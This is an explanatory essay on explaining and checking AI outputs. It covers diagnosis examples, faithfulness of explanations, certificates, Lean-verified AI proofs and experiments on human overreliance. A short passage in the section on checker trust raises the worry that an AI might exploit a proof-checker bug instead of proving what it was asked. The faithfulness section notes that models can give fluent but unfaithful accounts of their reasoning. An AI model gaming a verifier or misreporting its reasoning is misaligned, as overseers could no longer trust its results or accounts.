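# Explanation and the human ability to check, challenge and work with AI outputs

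## What is an explanation of an AI output, and what do people need it for?

An explanation of an AI output is an account of how the system arrived at its answer, or of why the answer is right. The output may be a prediction, a recommendation, a proof, a program or a piece of text, and it often comes with neither. Suppose a family doctor has a patient who has felt tired for a year, and his iron stays low although he takes iron tablets. She gives his medical record to an AI system, which returns only the diagnosis of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten that damages the lining of the gut.

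She may want to do at least five things next. She could check whether the diagnosis is right for this patient. If she suspects that the system read someone else's blood results, she will want to dispute the diagnosis and get the hospital to correct the entry. She could build on it by planning a diet, testing the patient's children or, if the system keeps picking out a kind of patient whom doctors miss, starting a study of why. She will also work with the same system tomorrow, so it would help to know which cases it handles well and when to overrule it. And on Thursday she has to discuss the diagnosis with colleagues, who will ask why they should believe it.

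### Why people call these systems black boxes

Some medical programs of the 1970s could explain their conclusions to some extent. Systems such as Mycin, which advised on bacterial infections, drew their conclusions from if-then rules that human experts had supplied. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), the explanation programs of that period aimed to put the goals and strategies behind a conclusion into words.

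Most current systems have no such rules to read out. A neural network turns its input into an output using billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, point out that no single readable module produces the output. Patterns and exceptions emerge from interactions among huge numbers of weights, which makes the network both capable and hard to inspect. An engineer could print every weight in the doctor's system and still be unable to tell her why it ranked coeliac disease above a bleeding ulcer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network compute. Chater and Myers credit them with real insights but doubt that the approach will be practical on its own.

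Secrecy is a separate cause of opacity. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) follows the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in distinguishing systems too complex for anyone to comprehend from proprietary systems, which their makers may understand. Commercial language models are usually both. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much AI developers disclose, gave the average company 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data and training compute were among the things companies disclosed least. A company could end this kind of opacity by publishing what it knows, though that would not make the model's weights any easier to read. Disclosure would still help the doctor, who could then find out whether the training records included patients like hers.

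### Process explanation, justification and certificate

People use the word "explanation" loosely. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) notes that some researchers treat it as a synonym for "justification". It helps to distinguish three things, because the doctor could receive any one of them without the others.

A process explanation describes how the system arrived at its output. For this patient, the explanation might be that the low iron, the failed tablets and a sister with thyroid disease raised the score for coeliac disease, while his normal weight lowered it.

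A justification consists of reasons or evidence that the output is correct, whether or not the system used them. For example, a network might suggest coeliac disease in a patient whose iron tablets aren't working. The disease damages the part of the gut that absorbs iron, which would account for the tablets having no effect. The doctor could find this reason in a textbook, and it would be just as good if the network had reached its answer another way.

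A certificate is extra information that makes an answer much easier to confirm than to find. Say the system points her to one page in the record, a six-year-old biopsy report from another hospital. The report describes the flattened gut lining typical of coeliac disease, but nobody followed it up. The system had to go through several hundred other pages to find it, but she can read it in a minute. The report leaves some doubt, because a few other conditions also flatten the lining, whereas a proof that a computer can check step by step leaves very little.

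*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between explanation and justification, but with a different emphasis. An explanation describes how a decision came about, and a justification gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to the person who receives it. The emphasis differs because of the paper's subject matter. A diagnosis is true or false, so its justification has to address the facts, whereas with a loan or a place in the queue for a donated organ, people want to know whether the decision was fair and followed the rules.

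*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) applies a related distinction from the philosophy of action to algorithms. A motivating reason is the one that moved someone to act. A normative reason counts in favour of the act, whatever moved the person. Babic and colleagues want people to judge AI systems the way an American appeals judge reviews a trial decision. The appeals judge looks for legal errors and asks whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover what went on in the trial judge's mind.

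Babic and colleagues conclude that understanding a system is not sufficient for trusting it, which seems right. In one of their examples, a simple, fully transparent program manages an organ queue by legitimate medical criteria, except that it lowers the chances of any patient who drives a red sports car. Nobody who knew how it worked would trust it. But the example also shows that an explanation of the process can reveal a flaw that is hard to see in the results. A patient who saw only the finished queue, with a respectable medical reason beside each name, might never learn that the program penalizes people for the car they drive.

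### The common forms, and what makes an explanation faithful

Explanations of single outputs mostly come in four forms. One is feature importance, which shows how much each part of the input influenced the output. In a loan example from Tajouri and colleagues, the system starts from an average risk score of 0.4, adds 0.2 for a low income and 0.3 for two recent defaults, and subtracts 0.1 for a stable job. The final score is 0.8, and the system refuses the loan.

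Explanation by example shows a case alongside similar ones. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on medical software, describes one such tool, which shows how much a patient with chronic lung disease walks each day alongside the figures for patients of similar age and disease severity.

A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, as in "had your income been ten per cent higher, you would have received the loan". This suits the way people ask for reasons. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, found that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another.

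A rationale is an explanation in ordinary language, and it may draw on knowledge that isn't in the input. Many language models also write out a "chain of thought", a series of steps before the final answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) notes that researchers introduced the technique mainly to get better answers, and that users began to read the steps as an explanation as well.

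A process explanation is faithful if it matches what the system actually did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words its answer depended on, but instead highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions as a result, even though every explanation was false. Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful the worst case. For instance, a judge might consult a program's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend and mistake the attached reasons for the program's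 real ones.

Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, because an explanation short enough to read has to leave out most of what a large network computed, and the omitted part will matter for some inputs. Several popular methods fit a simple model that imitates the network around one case, then explain the simple model instead of the network. Babic and colleagues compare this to laying a straight line against a curve. The line fits well at the point of contact and poorly elsewhere, so the explanation given to one loan applicant would not hold for the next. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees, and to look for the tasks and inputs where an explanation is faithful enough to use. People also want one or two causes picked out for them, so a complete account of the doctor's coeliac result would be no use to her.

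A reader cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful to the process that produced the output. If she knew that process well enough to judge, she would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and seeing whether the system's answer changes. Sun finds that different tests measure different properties and that an improvement on one often does not carry over to another. Rationales need particular caution, because a language model can produce a fluent account of its reasoning that bears no reliable relation to the computation. Chater and Myers add that people, too, often make up sensible reasons afterwards for choices whose causes they cannot observe.

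This doesn't affect a justification in the same way. The biopsy report is evidence of coeliac disease regardless of what happened inside the network. But if the doctor is worried that the system read the wrong patient's blood results, she needs a faithful process explanation.

### Two versions of the claim

Much of the argument for explainable AI rests on the idea that people need explanations to check an AI output, dispute it, build on it, work with the system or use its output in a group's reasoning. The strong version of this idea is that people cannot do these things without an explanation. The weaker version is that they can, but with more effort, less often or less reliably.

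*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) treats explanation as a search for a path through networks of knowledge. Its model implies that explanation can fail even when communication is perfect and nobody has a motive to mislead. An explainer who knows more may even find it harder to explain. If the strong form is true, people will never be able to check outputs of that kind, whereas the weak form may only mean that checking them takes a lot of effort.

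The usual counterexample to the strong form is paracetamol. Doctors have prescribed it for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, and Babic and colleagues argue that trials, regulators and physicians earn the public's trust when the mechanism isn't known. This is a good argument against the view that people always need a process explanation. It is a weaker objection to the strong form if justifications also count as explanations, because a clinical trial is a justification. Trials also measure a drug's effects across many patients, while the doctor has to assess a single diagnosis.

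People who use unexplained outputs at work describe something closer to the weak form. In *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025), nine of ten interviewees who worked with AI tools for engineering design complained that the outputs came without explanation. They still checked the outputs, by trial and error and by tracing doubtful items back to the source text, and one described treating the output as a rough draft. All 15 scientists in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) also found ways around the missing information, and some routinely checked AI-generated claims a second time. But the study also reports that participants could not adopt outputs whose sources they could not trace, so the missing information ruled out some uses. These are people's own accounts, and they don't show how many errors the extra checking caught.

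The kind of explanation the doctor needs may also depend on the activity. To check the diagnosis she needs evidence about this patient, and a justification or a certificate could be enough. American rules are broadly consistent with this. Software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the data, methods and validation studies behind the software, along with the patient information it used and anything that was missing, even if the software is complex or proprietary. Most of this is justification. The part closest to a process explanation is an account of how the software's logic applied to the patient, such as which criteria in a clinical guideline he met. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify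 for the exemption, because clinicians would not have time for the review. Even when people can review an explanation, they may not review it well, and many explanations do not help people catch errors.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that developers and authorities have to show that a system is reliable, while an affected person who disputes a decision has to find the error in their own case. A patient whom the system has confused with someone else needs to know which facts it used, because hearing that it is right 95 per cent of the time does not help him find the mistake.

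Building on a result can require more explanation than checking it. Sokol and Flach give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. They argue that most of its mastery is inaccessible to humans because the program lacks transparency. Anyone can check that AlphaGo won a game by looking at the final board, but that is of little help to a player who wants to learn from its moves.

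To work with a system, people need to know how it behaves in general. According to Mueller and colleagues, members of a team must be able to predict one another's actions and maintain shared knowledge and assumptions about roles, skills and goals. Even a perfect explanation of why the system diagnosed coeliac disease in one case would do little to help the doctor predict how it will assess a rash in another.

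The doctor still needs reasons to give at Thursday's meeting. Miller asks readers to imagine a specialist who recommends surgery that will keep them off work for weeks and who, when they ask why, can only say that it feels right. The doctor would be in the same position if she could offer only the system's two words. In medicine and law, having to justify decisions to others is part of the job, with or without AI. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that reasons let colleagues assess a claim, find where they disagree and take the claim further, even if those reasons don't mirror the thinking that produced it. If so, the biopsy report and the textbook account of iron absorption would be enough for the doctor on Thursday, and she could defend both without knowing anything about the network's weights.

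## When can people check an AI answer without understanding it?

The doctor could confirm her patient's diagnosis from one biopsy report without knowing how the system had reached it. The report left some doubt, and she needed medical training to read it. In mathematics and computing, the difference in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it can be much greater, and a check can leave no doubt.

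### Finding and checking

Graph colouring is a textbook example of a problem whose answers can be hard to find but are easy to check. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and the task is to give every point one of three colours so that no line connects two points of the same colour. For 100 points there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible colourings, a number with 48 digits. Good programs avoid trying most of them, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every large graph. If the graph has 250 lines, a person can check a finished colouring by comparing the colours at the two ends of each line. The check is the same whether a mathematician or a neural network produced the colouring, and it doesn't require an explanation of the method.

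A program's "no" can be much harder to check than its "yes". Suppose three colours are not enough to colour a graph so that joined points always differ. The program may be able to show this by listing four points that are all joined to one another, which a person can check quickly. But many graphs that need a fourth colour contain no such set of four points, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for all of them.

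With only two colours, both answers have a certificate. A "yes" can be checked from the colouring itself, and a "no" from a ring with an odd number of points, since alternating two colours around such a ring always produces a clash. *Certifying Algorithms*, a 2011 survey by McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer, uses this example to discuss programs that return a certificate, or "witness", with every answer. Once the user or a short separate program has checked the witness, the user knows that the answer is right, even if the program that produced it has bugs. The guarantee covers only that answer. Checking answers one at a time suits neural networks, because their makers can rarely prove anything about how they will behave in general.

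### A counterexample that anyone can check

In 2026 Anthropic's model Fable helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known algebra problem from 1939. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers (complex numbers, in the usual version) into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The derivatives of such a map can be used to compute a quantity called the Jacobian determinant at each point. Where it isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and a second polynomial map undoes the first.

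A counterexample therefore needs a constant, non-zero determinant and two points that land on the same spot. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map in full. It takes (x, y, z) to a new point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The first point is (0, 0, −1/4). Its x and y are both zero, so every term vanishes except the z in the first line, and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0).

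Now take (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The three coordinates come to:

- (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The result is (−1/4, 0, 0) again, so the two points collide. A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), lands there too.

The determinant is −2 everywhere. This is easy to see at the origin, where the map is approximately (z, y, 2x). Checking it elsewhere means multiplying out the polynomials and confirming that everything except the −2 cancels. Tao calls this a brief calculation, and a computer algebra program does it at once.

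Someone can follow the arithmetic and see that a famous conjecture is false without understanding why such a map exists. Tao's count of the coefficients makes the map's existence more surprising. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which must vanish, but there are only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each of the three coordinates. Tao thinks it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found the map. The check also gives no evidence about the conjecture in two dimensions, which was still open when he wrote. Mathematicians have since explained the example geometrically, but the arithmetic had already shown that the conjecture was false.

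### Seventeen million lines of Lean

A certificate can also be too long for anyone to read, provided a computer can check it. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 175,187 files of code in the proof language Lean, about 17 million lines in total, with a four-page note and no paper.

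In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) reports that the code contains no comments and that Alpöge admits in the note to not having mastered large parts of the argument. The note also mentions a prose draft of more than 250,000 pages. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that Alpöge later called that number a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages, though few people will read even that much.

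*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the proof. If the kernel works correctly and accepts every step, the theorem follows from the axioms, however strange the proof is. As with a coloured graph, checking takes far less work than finding. Alpöge's note dates the work from 6 October to 16 November. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records a run in which one checker accepted all 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, on 64 processor threads.

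Formal proofs used to take so much work that the people who wrote them knew them in detail. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 an Anthropic system wrote 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. When no person has written or read the code, several questions remain open even after the proof checker Lean accepts it.

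### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. He lists four questions that people should ask about any Lean proof, especially one that an AI wrote.

Buzzard starts with whether the formal statement matches the theorem that mathematicians have in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes it in two lines of Lean that look right but let the numbers be zero, and since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile. This mistake would come to light when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier than intended would be more dangerous, because the statement might then have a valid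 proof. Lean's developers warn in its language reference that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

For the Riemann hypothesis this was the easy part. Mathlib, the large library of mathematics that Lean users built together, already contained a statement of it that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The statement is a single line: if zeta of s is zero, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1 (where the classical function has no value), then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have written it to suit the proof.

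Other theorems are much harder to state. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions that matter. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and of about 290 results with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

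Next, Buzzard asks whether the code compiles. When Anthropic sent him its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the proof until the company lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported that the code compiled, and all got the same exported file.

The code could also prove something other than what it appears to prove. Somewhere in 17 million lines, a file could redefine a term so that the last line looks like the Riemann hypothesis but means something trivial. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and draws only on Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's code could change its meaning. They then compared it with the theorem in his library using two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche,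 a new proof checker. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, comparator also checks that a proof uses no axioms beyond a permitted list. Without such a check, a proof could take its own conclusion as an axiom. Sutherland found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Finally, the kernel might have a bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check in the kernel. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report. The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a checker written independently in another programming language, because of an unrelated bug in that checker.

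To rule out anything similar, people ran the Riemann proof through Lean's kernel, through con-leche and a related checker called con-ron, and through several other checkers that outsiders had written in different languages. The checkers read an exported copy that contained only data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. A formal proof that assumes set theory shows that con-leche and con-ron cannot accept a false proof.

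On 21 November the communities announced the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They certify that the statement and the proof are correct and say that all four of Buzzard's criteria hold. Some of the slowest runs had not finished, and Maier notes that Buzzard was waiting for one of them. Four days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a proof of the same theorems, written with Claude and about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this proof passed comparator and all six available kernels after five hours.

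So within a week there was no reasonable doubt that the hypothesis is true. Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November the guide ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. The communities end their announcement by looking forward to work that explains the new ideas, and mathematicians disagree about how much the proof is worth until then.

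### When the code and the paper differ

Alpöge published code without a written proof, so the two could not disagree. OpenAI published both a written proof and code for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can when an outside force acts on the fluid. Torres (2026) reports in *Navier-Stokes provenance dispute, Fields Medalists declaration, AI peer review* that the proof took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours.

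Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a paper can be wrong even if Lean accepts its formal version. They asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to translate a short, deliberately faulty proof into Lean. The theorem, which is true, was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². The model found the right factors and wrote a valid Lean proof. A student who saw only that the check had passed would think the original proof was fine.

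They find less drastic differences between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a solution and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5 because its proof uses a different argument, so it is a weaker result. For a bound involving the fluid's pressure, the code contains a different inequality with a different argument.

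Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. In OpenAI's defence, it described the code as a formalization of the paper's results, which does not quite promise that the code follows every step of the paper's argument. Differences between the code and the paper may also be common when an AI writes the formal version. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared Anthropic's code with the published papers and found that the intermediate results often differ in scope or wording. None of the differences he examined established an error in the code or the papers.

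How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the paper. A person who only wants to know whether such a flow can break down can rely on Lean. But a mathematician who borrows the lemma with m + 4 derivatives relies on prose that the Lean code does not verify, so someone has to referee that prose in the ordinary way. AI-written prose sometimes contains errors. Buzzard notes that a sign error led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which had Lean code.

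A faithful translation requires resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose. Bastounis and colleagues also show that this is in general harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve in every case. But this result covers all possible texts, and comparing one lemma with one piece of code may be easy. When they told GPT-6 Astra which lemma worried them, it found the missing derivative in under four minutes.

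### Is trusting a checker just deference?

Hardly anyone who now believes the Riemann hypothesis has run a checker on it, and those who have used a checker that someone else wrote. In *Human skepticism and formal verification*, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman (2026) believes claims that people have verified in Lean but describes this as "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks mathematicians should hold themselves to a standard by which they don't know a result is true until they have studied it and convinced themselves.

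He is right that this is deference, but it differs from taking an expert's word because anyone with the hardware can repeat the check. Sutherland's page has the exported proof and the commands to run. The fastest checker needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes under four minutes on a large machine. If Alpöge or Anthropic had made a mistake or wanted to deceive people, their reputation would not have helped the proof pass.

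Using several independent checkers also helps, though less than one might think. In the Collatz case, two checkers failed on the same false proof. De Moura points out that this took two distinct bugs and that an up-to-date version of nanoda would have caught the false proof. But AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of proving what it was asked to prove. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an AI agent try this unless told to.

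Breitner, who wrote con-leche, thought the real remedy was a checker that had itself been proved correct. His first attempt was close to a certifying algorithm. The program produced a justification for every step in a simpler logical system, but this made it too slow for practical use, and he gave it up. With con-leche, a single proof covers every run of the checker. That proof assumes set theory and had to be checked by a program too, so a little trust is always needed, both in small public programs that thousands of other proofs also depend on and in foundations that most mathematicians already accept.

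Mathematicians have always deferred to one another. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each an axiom or derived from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and says he knows of no mathematician who ever submitted a paper that strictly followed it. Readers fill the gaps with their own judgement, and for results outside their field they usually take a colleague's word. This does not always work well. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft of a proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that an expert had been reading the draft for months, and that within hours people using AI models reported problems in it.

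Friedman's other point is harder to answer. Mathematicians correct their mental picture of a claim by trying to refute it, and over the years this builds the intuition that lets an expert see quickly what a problem needs. A passed check neither corrects that picture nor builds that intuition. But this argument is about learning, and it gives no reason to doubt the check's result on the theorem.

### Where there is no certificate

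Most questions that people bring to AI systems have no certificate of this strength. A certificate works when the question is exact enough for a mechanical test to settle and the problem contains everything the answer depends on. For example, the two colliding points refute the Jacobian conjecture regardless of any facts outside the problem.

Medicine rarely offers a proof that can be checked on its own. A biopsy report is about as close as a diagnosis comes, and it still depends on outside facts, such as whether the laboratory labelled the sample correctly. If the question is whether to operate or wait, no document can prove the answer right in advance. Even the outcome may not prove it, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

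Law is similar. Suppose a tenant asks an AI system whether she can fight an eviction. She can easily check whether a cited case exists and whether her landlord gave the required number of days' notice. But if the law also requires the landlord to have behaved reasonably, she can't confirm that part without going over the arguments herself, and two competent judges might disagree. Even if the rule were written in a formal language, she would still face Buzzard's first question, whether the formal statement means what people intended, and "reasonable" has no equivalent of Mathlib's one line.

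Policy forecasts also take a long time to check against results. A city council that wants to know whether a charge on cars will reduce asthma can check the system's arithmetic and sources today, but it will take years to see what happens to asthma rates. Even then, someone has to estimate how many people would have fallen ill without the charge. In the meantime, the council has to weigh the system's reasons, which may persuade its members whether or not the forecast is right.

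## Do explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes?

Reasons can persuade people of a wrong answer as well as a right one. Researchers have run many experiments on whether an AI's explanations help people tell the two apart. In the standard version, participants see a case, such as a hotel review that may be fake, and an AI's recommendation. Some also see an explanation. Each then makes the final decision. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often people accept correct recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones (overreliance).

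### Why a rise in accuracy can mislead

Explanations can raise people's overall accuracy while making them worse at catching an AI's mistakes. Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI that is right about 90 of them (the numbers are invented). Without explanations, they accept 80 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones, so they get 72 questions right by agreeing with the AI and 5 by overruling it. With explanations, they agree more often, accepting 90 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Their score rises from 77 to 83, but they catch only two of the AI's ten mistakes instead of five.

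With an AI that is right about only 70 questions, the same change in behaviour lowers the score:

| | AI right on 90 of 100 | AI right on 70 of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without explanations | 72 + 5 = 77 | 56 + 15 = 71 |
| With explanations | 81 + 2 = 83 | 63 + 6 = 69 |

People working with the better AI would have scored 90 by accepting all its recommendations. Many researchers therefore look for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. To beat the AI, people have to overrule it when it is wrong.

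Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight earlier experiments on explanations and found that none showed complementary performance, where people and the AI together do better than either alone. In one, on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, people with the AI's help 75 per cent, and the AI alone 87 per cent. Those experiments could not show whether the explanations helped people understand something or only made them defer more often to a system that was much better than they were.

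### When the AI is no better than the person

To test whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. On the reviews, the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. The researchers paid a bonus for scores above 90 per cent, which nobody could reach by copying the AI.

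Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most. No automatic method could produce reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so the researchers themselves wrote short arguments for the recommended answers.

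On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't add to the gain. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time. They were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's recommendations and confidence scores, and 88 per cent when they also saw explanations. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Highlights chosen by a human expert did no better than the AI's own.

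The result for the logic questions is partly due to the study's design, because someone had written a persuasive argument for every wrong answer the AI recommended. When the AI was wrong about a book review, though, people who saw an explanation did about 5 per cent better than people who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews easy to spot and learned to rely on it less.

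Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, asked 300 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a rule that explained it. The rule listed facts about the person that were enough to determine the AI's prediction, whatever the other facts were. Participants learned after each of 50 cases whether they had been right.

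On the income task, the AI's predictions made people more accurate, but adding the rule made no significant further difference. On the reoffending task, neither the predictions nor the rules helped significantly. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help did better than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanations. With 50 people in each group, the experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized benefit but could have missed a small one.

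Participants in this experiment could spot some bad advice. They followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change this. That is evidence against the strong claim that people need explanations to check an AI's advice, since participants caught some errors by looking at the case itself. But they caught too few to do better than the AI.

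These results fit the broader literature of the time. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that it could average experiments with different scoring. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either figure.

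Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on both fake hotel reviews and photographs of birds. On the hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the combination 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The result is discouraging for the use of human review to catch the errors of a system that is better than the reviewer.

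Their suggestion that researchers put less emphasis on explanations may go too far. Their average combines every kind of explanation, and they say they had too few studies to detect whether some kinds work in some settings. An average near zero could mean that explanations never help, or that a few help and most don't.

### Mazes

The maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) support the second reading. They start from the premise that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. In many earlier experiments, checking an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task without it. For example, someone checking an AI's answer to a question about a text still has to read the text. If the explanation saves no work, people have little reason to use it, and many accept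 the recommendation without checking.

Mazes allowed the researchers to vary the two kinds of effort separately. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI recommended one. It was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. The explanation was a coloured line from the start to the recommended exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

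In small mazes (10 squares by 10) and medium ones (25 by 25), the line made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes (50 by 50), people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. Following a line and looking for a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size.

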